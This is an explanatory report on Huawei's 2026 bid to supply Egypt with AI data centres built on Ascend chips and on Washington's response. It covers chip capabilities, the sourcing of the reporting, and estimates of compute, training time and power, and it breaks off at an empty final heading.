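# Huawei's bid to build Egypt's AI data centres and the American response (2026)

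## What is an AI data centre, and who sells the chips inside it?

On 26 August 2026 Bloomberg reported that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, had bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government with 2,008 of its Ascend chips. The US State Department responded by contacting Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about a rival American offer, according to The Next Web's *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling*. Nobody had yet confirmed a sale of Ascend chips outside China, which partly explains why diplomats took an interest in such a small order.

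### What the building contains

A data centre is a building full of computers that do work for people elsewhere. An ordinary one mainly stores information and runs routine programs such as databases, accounting software and online services, as Mohamed Azzam, a board member of the International Association for Management of Technology, explained in Alhurra's *Xi Visits Cairo Amid a U.S.-China AI Contest*. An AI data centre is built to train and run AI models, which requires a different processor.

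The main processor in an ordinary server, the CPU, is designed to handle long chains of varied instructions, many of which depend on the result of the one before. An AI model is mostly a huge collection of numbers, and using it means multiplying and adding those numbers billions of times. Most of these calculations don't depend on one another, so a chip can do many at once. An accelerator, or AI chip, is designed to do this, with thousands of small arithmetic units working side by side. Nvidia calls its accelerators GPUs (graphics processing units) because they were originally designed to draw video game graphics.

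A processor this fast sits idle if data reaches it too slowly, so manufacturers mount stacks of very fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), right next to it. HBM is expensive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that it costs $10 to $20 per gigabyte. Nvidia's H100, which analysts now use as the yardstick for other chips, has 80 gigabytes of HBM, and the H200, an update of the same design, has 141.

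Large models do not fit on one chip, so many chips share the work and constantly exchange partial results. This requires dedicated cables and switches that are far faster than those in an office network. Nvidia sells most of its Blackwell generation of chips in racks of 72 accelerators, wired to behave almost like a single machine. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated that one early version of this rack was priced at $3.2 million to $3.5 million. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, networking equipment brings in roughly 15 to 20 per cent of Nvidia's data centre revenue.

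The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate that the world's AI chips together matched more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts of electricity, about twice what New York City uses. That is roughly 700 watts for each H100's worth of computing, or about 1,500 H100s per megawatt, which is why people in the industry describe an AI data centre by its megawatts. Nearly all of that power turns into heat inside a few rows of cabinets. Fans cannot carry the heat away from the densest racks, so operators pipe liquid past the chips.

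### Training and inference

The chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training is the computation that produces a model from data. To build a phone app that translates menus, for example, engineers feed a model millions of Arabic sentences with their English translations, and after each batch the computers slightly adjust the model's numbers so that its next translations are closer to the correct ones. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request, such as when a tourist in Cairo points the app at a menu to read it in English.

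Training and inference place different demands on hardware. Training a large model can occupy thousands of linked accelerators for weeks, and one slow connection delays all the rest. An inference request takes moments and needs far fewer chips, but requests continue for as long as people use the app. Huawei's bid to Egypt covers both, with separate groups of chips for each.

### Who makes accelerators

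Most of the world's AI chips come from four American companies, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, and two Chinese ones, Huawei and Cambricon. Voronoi's *Ranked* compared five of the six for the last quarter of 2025, converting each chip's peak rated speed into H100 equivalents. The percentages below are calculated from those totals.

| Company | Accelerators | H100 equivalents shipped, Q4 2025 | Share of the five |
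|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | TPU | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | Instinct | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | Trainium | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | Ascend | 132,000 | 2.9% |

These proportions are rough, because peak ratings overstate the performance of some chips more than others. They also make a government's choice look wider than it is, because Google and Amazon design accelerators chiefly for their own data centres and rent out time on them. Epoch AI (2026), in its count of who owns the world's AI chips, assigned all of Google's and Amazon's to the two companies, but noted that sales of Google's chips to outside customers were about to begin. A state that wants to own the machines and keep them on its own soil must mostly choose between Nvidia, AMD and a Chinese supplier.

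Nvidia reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, up 110 per cent on the year before. That was about 93 per cent of the company's total revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). At that rate, Nvidia's data centre business takes in about $12 billion roughly every ten days. Huawei expects about the same amount from AI chips in the whole of 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026).

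### Huawei, from telecoms to AI chips

Huawei is the world's largest supplier of telecoms equipment and has worked in Egypt for decades. In 2019 the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which bars anyone from supplying listed organisations with controlled US goods and technology without a licence. American controls have since cut it off from the leading foreign chip factories, especially those of TSMC in Taiwan, which had made the core silicon for its Ascend accelerators. It now depends on Chinese factories and has become Nvidia's main rival in China.

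An export licence is a government's permission to ship a controlled product to a given country or buyer, often with conditions. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on these licences. Huawei's place on the Entity List restricts what others may sell to it, but does not by itself forbid Huawei to sell its products abroad. Washington also uses licences to control where American chips go, and has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. According to Fortune's *US Mulls Letting UAE Buy Over a Million Leading Nvidia Chips* (2025), it extended the rules in 2023 to other countries, including the United Arab Emirates, out of concern that China might get the chips through intermediaries. Egypt is also on the wider list, so an American offer to Cairo needs Washington's approval as well as Egypt's.

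The loss of foreign suppliers still limits what Huawei can make. Its Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, has not moved past the 7-nanometre generation of chips because the US and its allies block the sale of newer equipment, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Smaller numbers mean denser and more efficient chips, and TSMC is at least two generations ahead. For now, a shortage of memory limits Huawei's output even more. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). With Chinese memory alone, the figure could stay around 1 per cent through 2028.

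The Council on Foreign Relations also estimated about 4 per cent for 2026, deliberately using a generous assumption that Huawei would make two million AI chips that year. Shipments so far suggest that this was too generous. The market research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to Reuters and TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

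Nobody outside Huawei has a firm count of its Ascend chips. For 2025, Epoch AI estimated roughly 800,000, while the US Commerce Department said 200,000. Epoch AI suspects the department counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. IDC estimates that Huawei shipped more than 300,000 in the first half of that year alone, which is hard to reconcile with the department's figure unless the department used such a narrow definition.

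Huawei looks far stronger in its home market. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time of the interview, recalled in the Associated Press's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) that Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before export controls. American restrictions stalled its sales there, and by the time President Trump agreed to let it sell its H200 chip, Beijing had begun steering buyers towards Chinese chips. According to IDC, Nvidia accounted for 34 per cent of accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026 and Huawei for 28 per cent, with Alibaba's chip unit third at 7 per cent.

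Both companies' leaders make more dramatic claims. Tom's Hardware reported that Huang has put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), citing The Register, reports that Eric Xu of Huawei has said Ascend already outsells Nvidia there. Both men have an interest in making these claims, because Huang has been arguing that export controls lose America a market and Xu sells competing chips. IDC's shipment count is the better guide, although it counts weak and strong chips equally.

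Chinese chipmakers now hold more than half of their home market, but Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced models, according to Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of China's best-known AI developers, still use Nvidia hardware. Xu has conceded that a single Ascend chip cannot match one of Nvidia's, as the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog noted. Huawei compensates by linking very large numbers of Ascend chips together, which uses a lot of electricity.

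Huawei sells almost no AI chips outside China. Epoch AI attributes all of its Ascend chips to Chinese customers because it lacks evidence of significant sales elsewhere. Huawei had spent more than a year looking for foreign buyers before the Egyptian bid came to light. At a 2026 summit in Egypt, it had also released a reference design for AI data centres in northern Africa. iAfrica reported that Huawei used the event to promote its networking and power equipment as well as its computing, a range that would let a customer buy most of a data centre from Huawei alone.

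### Why governments care who the supplier is

The most obvious reason Washington and Beijing care who sells the chips is money. Nvidia made a profit of $65.3 billion in its latest quarter, and both governments would like their own companies to win the next decade's orders. The Egyptian order would be very small by comparison, but The Next Web points out that Huawei became the largest telecoms supplier by starting with small shipments to markets that others neglected. Adeli (2026) argues in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* that a completed sale would matter well beyond Egypt because American companies have so far dominated the international market for advanced AI computing.

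People who worry about dependence point to the software more than the chips. Programmers use Nvidia's accelerators through software called CUDA and Huawei's through software called CANN, and code written for one does not simply carry over to the other. Azzam worries about a country taking its processors, software and cloud services from a single company. He says switching later could require a large new investment and rebuilding some systems, and that Western suppliers pose the same risk. He thinks training local engineers and giving Egyptian companies a part in running the centre would reduce the risk.

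Another worry is who can access the data. A government may require the servers to be on its own territory, but Mohamed Magdy, a cybersecurity consultant, told Alhurra that location is only one part of data sovereignty, a state's practical control over its own data. The foreign supplier may still hold the encryption keys and send out the software updates. This matters more when the records are sensitive, and Huawei's proposal covers military and surveillance uses as well as other public services.

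Political influence is the hardest of these to measure. A supplier's home government may be able to hold back spare parts, new chips or updates years after a data centre opens. Azzam raises the possibility that US restrictions could interrupt deliveries to a Huawei-built centre even after it had started work. The Wilson Center's *Cloud Competition is Heating up in MENA and China Expands its Presence* treats Chinese cloud services and data infrastructure in the Middle East and North Africa as part of a push for political and economic influence that calls for a response. The United States has also used its position to exert influence. During the Biden administration, G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, agreed to divest from Huawei, which cleared the way for a $1.5 billion partnership with Microsoft.

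## What did Huawei offer Egypt?

Almost all the public information about Huawei's offer comes from one Bloomberg article, Mackenzie Hawkins's *Huawei AI Data Center Bid in Egypt Spurs US to Mull Counter* (26 August 2026). Hawkins had reviewed documents about the proposal and talked to unnamed people familiar with it. The Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah published an Arabic version with much of the same text, *"هواوي" تعرض على مصر بناء مراكز ذكاء اصطناعي.. وواشنطن تتحرك* (2026).

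The Egyptian government issued a tender, and Huawei submitted a bid. The bid did not commit Egypt to buying anything, because the government could still negotiate, choose another supplier or drop the project.

### Chips, schedule and uses

The larger part of the offer is a cloud for training AI models, with 1,408 accelerator chips from Huawei's newest series, the Ascend 950. The Next Web identifies the chips as the 950DT, which ranks above the older 910C. Many users would share the cloud's machines over a network. For example, a ministry could book some of the chips for a few weeks to train a model, then release them to another department.

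Another 600 chips would run finished models in two separate inference clusters. Huawei left open whether these would be more of the 950 series or the 910B, an older accelerator. Egypt might therefore get 2,008 chips of the newest generation, or a mixture in which three in ten are older. Huawei may have included the 910B because of supply or cost. Stan's *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (2026) reports that the 950 line was still in limited production in September. Until the chip type is settled, the offer is hard to compare with a rival's.

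Bloomberg estimated that even if all the chips were the newer model, the whole order would roughly match the capability of a few hundred of Nvidia's best processors. Mohamed Azzam told Alhurra that it would be a first step, with enough capacity for medium-sized uses in government and business.

Reports differ on how many data centres Huawei proposed. Bloomberg's headline refers to one, while Al-Eqtisadiah's version refers first to several and later to a contract for "the data centre". Business Today Egypt's *Huawei pitches Egypt on AI data center with advanced chips* (2026) describes a single large centre. A training cloud and two inference clusters could share one building or occupy three, and a government might well want to house military and civilian clusters separately.

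According to the documents, Huawei drew up a 12-month plan for building the project's infrastructure. If Egypt had signed on the day of Bloomberg's article, Huawei would have had to finish by late August 2027. Alhurra paraphrases the plan as a proposal to complete the whole project in 12 months, which goes slightly further than the Arabic text. Infrastructure presumably covers the building, power, cooling, networks and chips. Connecting them to government databases and training people to use the system could take longer.

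The schedule also assumes that Huawei can deliver a chip it had barely begun to install in China. The first cluster to use the 950DT began operating in mid-November 2026 in a coastal city in southern China, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). That was more than two months after Huawei's offer to Egypt became public.

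According to the documents and Hawkins's sources, the centres would handle military, surveillance and other public-sector work. The published accounts give no breakdown, so it is unclear whether the armed forces would use most of the machines or only a few.

Huawei made the proposal with iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition and surveillance company that, like Huawei, has been on the US Entity List since 2019. Their joint offer includes software for recognising people and vehicles, so Egypt would get applications as well as computing power. A rival offer of chips alone would match only part of the package.

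The companies described their plans in a 102-page presentation. One slide shows the insignia of China's Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the country's police, among examples of "basic video applications". The companies seem to have used Chinese police work as a reference for an Egyptian buyer. The slide is not evidence that the ministry has any part in the bid.

### What the claims rest on

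Hawkins's documents are the best evidence of what Huawei offered, because a written proposal records numbers and dates that a person might misremember. They are weaker evidence of what Egypt would receive, since a sales presentation describes what a company hopes to sell, and the buyer may negotiate much of it away.

Hawkins relied solely on unnamed people for parts of the story. The people who described the State Department's calls to American chip and software companies asked Bloomberg not to name them because the talks were confidential. Another person, familiar with Huawei's approach, said the company's strategy in Africa and elsewhere largely follows Beijing's diplomatic relations with each country. That is plausible, but it is one person's reading of Huawei's motives, and readers can't judge how much that person had seen.

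Nobody directly involved confirmed the bid on the record. Huawei and Microsoft declined to comment, and iFlytek, Egypt's foreign ministry, Nvidia and AMD did not respond to Bloomberg's questions. A State Department spokesperson said Egypt was "one of dozens of countries" with which the US was discussing American AI, but did not mention Huawei's offer.

Many outlets have since described the bid, but The Next Web, Alhurra and Business Today Egypt all attribute the details to Bloomberg, so their reports don't independently confirm it. Some details also changed in the retelling. Business Today Egypt described the 600 inference chips as a system "designed to control AI models as they are developed", but the chips would run models that had already been developed. Adeli wrote that a tender document in Cairo had revealed the bid, which could suggest that Egypt had published an official record of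 it. Hawkins had instead reviewed documents privately and spoken to unnamed people.

Commentators have added terms that the reporting does not give. theCUBE Research, a technology analysis firm, wrote that Huawei and iFlytek were proposing a "vendor-operated model", meaning that the suppliers would run the centre. Neither The Next Web nor Alhurra mentions this arrangement in its account of the documents. theCUBE Research also claimed that neither bidder imposes restrictions on use, but Bloomberg had found it unclear what an American offer would contain or whether Washington would limit how Egypt used the technology. Unless theCUBE Research had seen an American bid, it was guessing what one would contain.

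Azzam, whose remarks Alhurra presents as an outside expert's opinion, called Huawei's processors a less expensive alternative to Nvidia's. That may be true of Huawei's chips in general, but Egypt has not disclosed what Huawei would charge for the chips in this bid. Azzam also suggested that the centre could serve universities and startups, and through them other Arab and African markets. This would be a sensible use of spare capacity, but it is not a reported term of the bid.

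| Statement | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Huawei would build the infrastructure in 12 months | Documents |
| The package includes iFlytek's recognition technology | Documents |
| Huawei would supply 1,408 chips for training and 600 for inference | Documents and unnamed people |
| The centres would serve military, surveillance and other public-sector uses | Documents and unnamed people |
| The State Department approached Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft | Unnamed people |
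| Huawei's foreign strategy largely follows Beijing's diplomacy | One unnamed person |
| The order equals a few hundred of Nvidia's best chips | Bloomberg's estimate |
| Huawei's chips are the cheaper option | Azzam's opinion |
| The suppliers would run the centre | theCUBE Research's description |

### What nobody has disclosed

The most important missing detail is the price. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether Huawei was offering Egypt a bargain, perhaps to win a first foreign customer, or charging the full commercial rate. The financing is equally unclear. Egypt might pay from its budget, borrow from a Chinese bank or pay Huawei in instalments, and a cheap loan could matter more to Egypt than a discount on the chips.

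It is also unclear which part of the Egyptian state would sign the contract, since the reports refer only to "Cairo" or the Egyptian government. Bloomberg sent its questions to the foreign ministry, but that does not mean the ministry is the buyer. Because the listed uses include military and surveillance work, the buyer could be a civilian ministry acting for several others or a security body that publishes very little about its purchases.

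The coverage names no bidder apart from Huawei and its partner, though other Chinese or European companies may also have bid. Neither side has confirmed a date for the decision, and the reports don't give a closing date for bids. That closing date could have mattered a good deal to Washington, because if it had already passed by August, an American group would have needed Cairo to reopen the tender or negotiate outside it.

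### Would this be the first export of Ascend chips?

Bloomberg wrote that the project could become the first known export of Ascend accelerators. Huawei's earlier offers abroad had been for a few thousand chips each, and Bloomberg had seen no sign of a completed sale. Huawei may have exported some without announcing it, because a company under American sanctions has good reason not to advertise its customers. But a sizeable delivery would be hard to hide for long, since the buyer would need engineers, software support and a great deal of electricity.

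Adeli and Business Today Egypt make narrower claims than Bloomberg. Adeli applies "first" only to Huawei's most advanced Ascend processors, and Business Today Egypt applies it only to Huawei's major export deals for advanced AI chips. An earlier shipment of a few older chips would disprove Bloomberg's claim, but the other two could still be true.

Egypt could also lose its place to another country. In early September Malaysia was leaning towards the 910C for a national AI project, though Stan reported that nobody had signed anything. Huawei was also preparing to launch its AI chips in South Korea in the last quarter of 2026, according to Chen's *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge* (2026). Patrick's *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (2026) reported that in June Huawei was still only considering deploying them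 there.

On 30 November Huawei's cloud-computing business began selling overseas customers the use of its newest chips through its Ascend 950 service, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). The new 950DT cluster in southern China is also meant for foreign clients. ServerNews calls it an "export" cluster (the quotation marks are in the original). The cluster is a joint project of Huawei and several other Chinese companies and cost 1 billion yuan (about $150 million).

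A company in Brazil, for example, could send requests to the cluster over the internet and get answers back while every chip stayed in China. Huawei can sell that service without shipping accelerators abroad, getting them through customs or sending engineers to install them. The Egyptian bid, by contrast, would put the machines in Egypt. For a government that plans to process military and surveillance data, renting would be a poor substitute because the data would have to travel to computers in another country.

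Foreigners can now rent Ascend chips, but a completed sale to Egypt would still show that Huawei could spare more than a thousand of its best accelerators from a home market that is short of them, and that a foreign government was willing to risk American displeasure to own them. The bid alone shows only that Huawei was willing to make the offer.

### Were the US and China bidding against each other?

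Bloomberg also suggested this might be the first time the United States and China had competed directly for the same government tender for an AI data centre. Until then, their companies had mostly sold in different places. American AI companies and diplomats had concentrated on Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates and had not treated Egypt as much of a market.

According to The Next Web, Brazil is building two AI supercomputers, one Chinese and one American. This lets it buy from both countries without making them compete for a single contract. In Egypt, a single tender could force a choice between them, although Cairo could split the work if the rules allowed it.

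The description is accurate only if the Americans made a bid. In August the State Department was sounding out companies, and none had publicly agreed to take part. Even Bloomberg's headline described Washington as only mulling a counter-offer. Just before the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, arrived in Cairo on 1 September, Alhurra reported that it was still unclear whether the Americans had submitted anything.

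In a summary on the same site two weeks later, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*, Lee (2026) wrote more definitely that Washington had responded to Huawei's bid "with a rival offer". This may be shorthand for the effort that Bloomberg described, and by itself it is weak evidence of a formal bid in the same tender. On the August evidence, Huawei was the only bidder, and the US government was looking for companies to put forward.

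### Did Egypt test the chips?

Some accounts describe Egypt as "testing" Huawei's Ascend chips. In a real trial, Huawei would lend or sell Egypt a few servers, and Egyptian engineers would run their own models on them. They might measure how quickly a model answered questions in Arabic, how often a chip failed and how much work it took to adapt programs written for Nvidia's hardware. A careful buyer might well ask for such a trial before ordering 2,008 accelerators.

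Bloomberg reported that Huawei made an offer in response to a tender, and no trial has turned up in the English-language coverage. Business Today Egypt called it a proposal. Al-Monitor's *Xi makes first Egypt visit in decade* (2026) called it a bid involving more than 2,000 chips, and Lee was still calling it a bid in mid-September.

Huawei had been promoting AI data centres in Egypt before then. At its summit there in the spring, it presented its plans to government officials, industry partners and technology executives, according to Arab Finance's *Huawei unveils North Africa AI strategy at AI Data Center Innovation Summit* (2026). This was marketing, and Huawei could publish its reference design for the region without having any Ascend chips in the country.

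A private trial remains possible, since companies often lend hardware to likely customers without announcing it. But a serious trial of the 950DT before August would have come before Huawei had one working cluster of those chips in China. The older 910B would have been easier to supply.

The confusion probably comes from the web address of the Bloomberg article that Adeli links to, which mentions Egypt and contains the words "ascend chips test us tech diplomacy". The phrase means that Huawei's chips are putting American diplomacy to the test, but a reader who stops at "test" could take it to mean a test of Ascend chips in Egypt.

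Two more passages in the Arabic version could be misread. One subheading translates as "Egypt tests global demand for Huawei chips", which refers to whether foreigners want to buy them. Elsewhere, the article predicts that the outcome of the contest will test the capabilities of Huawei's chips, American chip diplomacy and Egypt's ability to balance between the two powers. The test of the chips could begin only after Egypt had bought some and started running them.

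## How much computing power would 2,008 Ascend chips provide?

If every chip were a 950DT, Huawei's offer would give Egypt the rated computing power of just under 1,000 of Nvidia's H100s, which first shipped in 2022, or between 265 and 480 of its much newer B300s. The chips could train a respectable national language model in a few weeks, but there are far too few to train a leading one. They would probably fall short of their rated performance, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's.

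### The chips on paper

Engineers rate an accelerator by how many calculations it can do per second. One PFLOPS is a million billion (10^15) of them per second. The rating depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. Sixteen bits is the cautious choice for training. Eight bits roughly doubles the speed but makes each calculation less exact, and four bits is mostly used for running finished models.

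| | Ascend 950DT | Ascend 910C | Ascend 910B | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (PFLOPS) | 0.49–0.55 | 0.78 | about 0.39 | about 2.3 |
| 8-bit speed (PFLOPS) | 0.92–1.03 | no native support | no native support | about 4.5 |
| 4-bit speed (PFLOPS) | 1.8–2.0 | no native support | no native support | 13.5 |
| Memory | 96 GB (144 GB planned) | 128 GB | 64 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s | – | 8 TB/s |
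| Link speed, both directions | 1.7 TB/s (2 TB/s planned) | 0.8 TB/s | – | 1.8 TB/s |
| Power | about 1.6 kW, as a share of a full cabinet | – | – | up to 1.4 kW, chip alone |

Most of these figures are manufacturers' ratings, which describe what a chip could do if it ran without any delays. The lower speeds for the 950DT are the totals Huawei's product page lists for a 64-chip cabinet, divided by 64. The higher speeds are for the fastest of the chip's three versions. Lockwood, whose website catalogues AI hardware, took them from a Huawei white paper.

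The table gives the 910B half the 910C's speed. This is an inference from Architects' Tech Alliance's *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Detailed Specs Comparison (2025‑2028 Roadmap)*, which describes the 910C as two 910Bs in one package. The source is weak, but Epoch AI's memory figures fit that description, with 64 gigabytes for the 910B and 128 for the 910C.

The chips in the cabinet on sale have less memory and slower links than Huawei first announced. Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, promised a 950DT with 144 gigabytes of memory and links of 2 terabytes per second. The cabinet's chips have 96 gigabytes and 1.68 terabytes per second. The accounts of the Egyptian bid don't specify which version it includes.

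The 950DT is slower than the older 910C at 16-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI attributes to Huawei shrinking the silicon. The 910C has two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them reportedly made by TSMC, while the 950 has two of about 400. Smaller pieces are less likely to contain defects, which matters more for the 950 because it depends much more on SMIC, whose process is less mature. The newer chip makes up for this with faster memory, much faster links and the ability to work in 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. A customer who trains only in 16-bit would see less improvement than they might expect from the model numbers.

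### Checking Bloomberg's estimate

According to Al-Eqtisadiah's translation, Bloomberg compared the Ascend chips with the most powerful Nvidia chips that customers could buy, under typical training settings. The B300 is a reasonable stand-in for those Nvidia chips. The calculation multiplies the rating of one 950DT by 2,008, then divides by the rating of one B300. The table below uses the slower 950DT from Huawei's cabinet.

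| Measure | One 950DT | 2,008 of them | One B300 | B300s needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit arithmetic | 1.78 PFLOPS | 3,580 PFLOPS | 13.5 PFLOPS | 265 |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 0.486 PFLOPS | 976 PFLOPS | 2.3 PFLOPS | 424 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 8,032 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 1,004 |

With the fastest version of the 950DT, the 16-bit answer rises to about 480, so "a few hundred" is a fair description. The 2.3 PFLOPS figure for Nvidia is consistent with SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, which put a 910C at one third of a Blackwell chip.

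If Huawei supplied 910Bs for the 600 inference chips, the 16-bit total would drop only slightly, to the equivalent of about 400 B300s. The loss would be greater in practice, because operators prefer to run trained models in 8-bit or 4-bit form, and the 910B doesn't natively support 8-bit or 4-bit floating point.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei per chip to grow from about 7 times to about 17.5 times in 2027, as Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, arrives. If that happens, all 2,008 Ascend chips together would match the computing power of roughly 115 of Nvidia's best chips by the end of a 12-month build.

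### Why peak speed misleads

The comparison in the last row of that table is very different from those in the first two, and for some work it is the better guide. When a language model writes a reply, the chip must read the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) again for every new token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, takes up 70 gigabytes. A 950DT can read that much data about 57 times a second, so a single user could get at most 57 tokens a second from one chip. A B300 could manage about 114. Nvidia's chip is therefore only twice as fast for this job, although its 4-bit rating is around seven times higher.

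Memory size matters too. The same 70-gigabyte model fits on one 950DT with some room left for users' conversations, but a 910B has only 64 gigabytes, so each copy would need two. The 600 inference chips could therefore hold 600 copies of the model if they were 950DTs and 300 if they were 910Bs. This makes Huawei's unsettled choice between the two more important than their computing speeds alone suggest.

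Performance also depends on the links between chips. The 1,408 training chips would fill exactly 22 of Huawei's cabinets. Xu originally planned for groups of up to 8,192 chips, but Huawei's product page offers the system only in groups of 64 or 1,024. On those figures, Egypt's training cloud would be too big for one fast group, and some of the traffic would have to cross a slower network. Even inside a large group, Epoch AI points out, data may not reach a distant chip at Huawei's quoted link speed, which is the rate at which a chip can put data into the shared network. Nvidia guarantees full speed between any two chips, but only within a rack of 72.

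Software can change the result more than any of these. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis measurement in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another.

The 910C's 16-bit rating is 79 per cent of the H100's, but Lockwood cites a report that DeepSeek's researchers found the chip delivered about 60 per cent of the H100's performance in inference. This finding comes from one company and covers only inference, and the newer 950DT has a different design. If the 950DT fell short of its rating by a similar share, the table's figure of 424 B300s would fall to about 320.

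### What could Egypt train?

A rough calculation shows what the 1,408 training chips could do. It rests on the following assumptions:

- Each chip has a 16-bit peak of 0.486 PFLOPS, or 4.86 × 10^14 operations per second.
- The chips achieve 30 per cent of that peak on average.
- They all work on one model for 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, without a long breakdown.

The 30 per cent is about what Huawei's own researchers reported in 2025 when they trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a very large model, on Ascend chips. A team with less experience could easily do worse. Multiplying step by step:

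1. 1,408 chips × 4.86 × 10^14 = 6.84 × 10^17 operations per second at peak.
2. 30 per cent of that = 2.05 × 10^17 operations per second achieved.
3. Over 90 days, that makes about 1.6 × 10^24 operations in total.

Engineers estimate that training a model takes 6 operations per parameter for each token of text. Two are the multiplication and addition done with each parameter when the model makes a prediction. The other four are used to work backwards through the model and calculate how each parameter should change. At that rate, 1.6 × 10^24 operations would train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 3.8 trillion tokens.

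| Task | Operations | Time on 1,408 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt an existing 70-billion-parameter model with 10 billion tokens of new text | 4.2 × 10^21 | 6 hours |
| Train a 30-billion-parameter Arabic model on 1 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^23 | 10 days |
| Train a 70-billion-parameter model on 3.8 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10^24 | 90 days |
| Match 20,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips working for 90 days at the same 30 per cent | 1.1 × 10^26 | over 16 years |

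The model in the second row is a plausible size for a national Arabic-language model such as Egypt's Karnak. Egypt could train one from scratch several times a year and still have most of the machine's time left for ministries. A lack of good Arabic text might well limit training before a lack of computing power did.

The last row is a proxy for a leading model of 2026. AI companies rarely publish how much computing their newest models took, but Epoch AI says that training a frontier model requires tens of thousands of chips, and 20,000 is at the low end of that range. Switching to 8-bit training would cut Egypt's times roughly in half, but training the model in the last row would still take too long to be practical. Achieving 15 per cent of peak instead of 30 would double the times.

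The first row is probably the most relevant for a government. Adapting an existing free model is much cheaper than training a new one. Alhurra's expert, Mohamed Azzam, listed uses such as healthcare, agriculture and public utilities, which would seldom need a new model.

### How much electricity would the chips use?

Huawei rates its 64-chip cabinet at about 100 kilowatts. At that density, 2,008 chips would occupy a little over 31 cabinets and draw about 3.1 megawatts. Cooling and power-supply losses might add 30 per cent, for a total of about 4 megawatts, or 36 gigawatt-hours over a year of constant use. Separate networking cabinets would add somewhat more. Xu's plan for the largest system had one for every four cabinets of chips.

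Four megawatts is modest for an AI data centre but high for this amount of computing. At the world average of about 1,500 H100 equivalents per megawatt, the same computing would need well under 1 megawatt. That average may leave out some of the equipment inside Huawei's cabinets, so the difference is probably smaller, but Egypt would still pay more for electricity for as long as it ran the less efficient chips.

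The figure assumes 950DTs throughout and chips that are busy all the time. A training cloud with gaps between bookings would use less.

### Moving software to Ascend

Most AI developers work in a framework such as PyTorch rather than programming the chip directly. The framework calls small, finely tuned programs known as kernels to do the heavy arithmetic. Kernels run through CUDA on Nvidia's chips and through CANN on Huawei's.

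Programs that use mostly standard components are easier to move to Ascend. Huawei has connected Ascend to PyTorch, so an ordinary model may need only small changes. A team that has written its own kernels for speed must rewrite them, then check that the model still gives the same answers, reorganise how the chips share the work and find out why some steps have become slow. Epoch AI says that CANN, which Huawei first released in 2018, is far less mature than CUDA and makes Ascend chips difficult to work with.

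The 950 series should make this easier. Earlier Ascend chips applied each instruction to a whole block of numbers, which is efficient but awkward to program and incompatible with code written for Nvidia. The 950 can also run many small threads side by side, as CUDA does. Huawei used some of the chip's scarce silicon for this feature, which suggests it sees programming difficulty as a serious obstacle to sales. Xu also promised to publish most of CANN's code by the end of 2025, so that outsiders could fix problems.

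DeepSeek, a Huawei customer, has also helped by releasing a set of software components for Ascend on 30 September 2026, according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). One of them lets developers use the same Python commands on Nvidia's and Huawei's hardware. Huxiu cautions that this does not transfer a whole model automatically, and that engineers must still tune it and check that it runs reliably. Still, an Egyptian team could use the fixes DeepSeek publishes instead of having to work them out alone.

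Egypt would have one advantage over a company with years of Nvidia code, because a new government cloud could start with programs written for Ascend. Code borrowed from elsewhere would be harder to use. Researchers usually publish code that they have tested on Nvidia's chips, so a university group in Cairo would have to adapt it or wait for someone else to do so.

### Has anyone trained a large model on Ascend?

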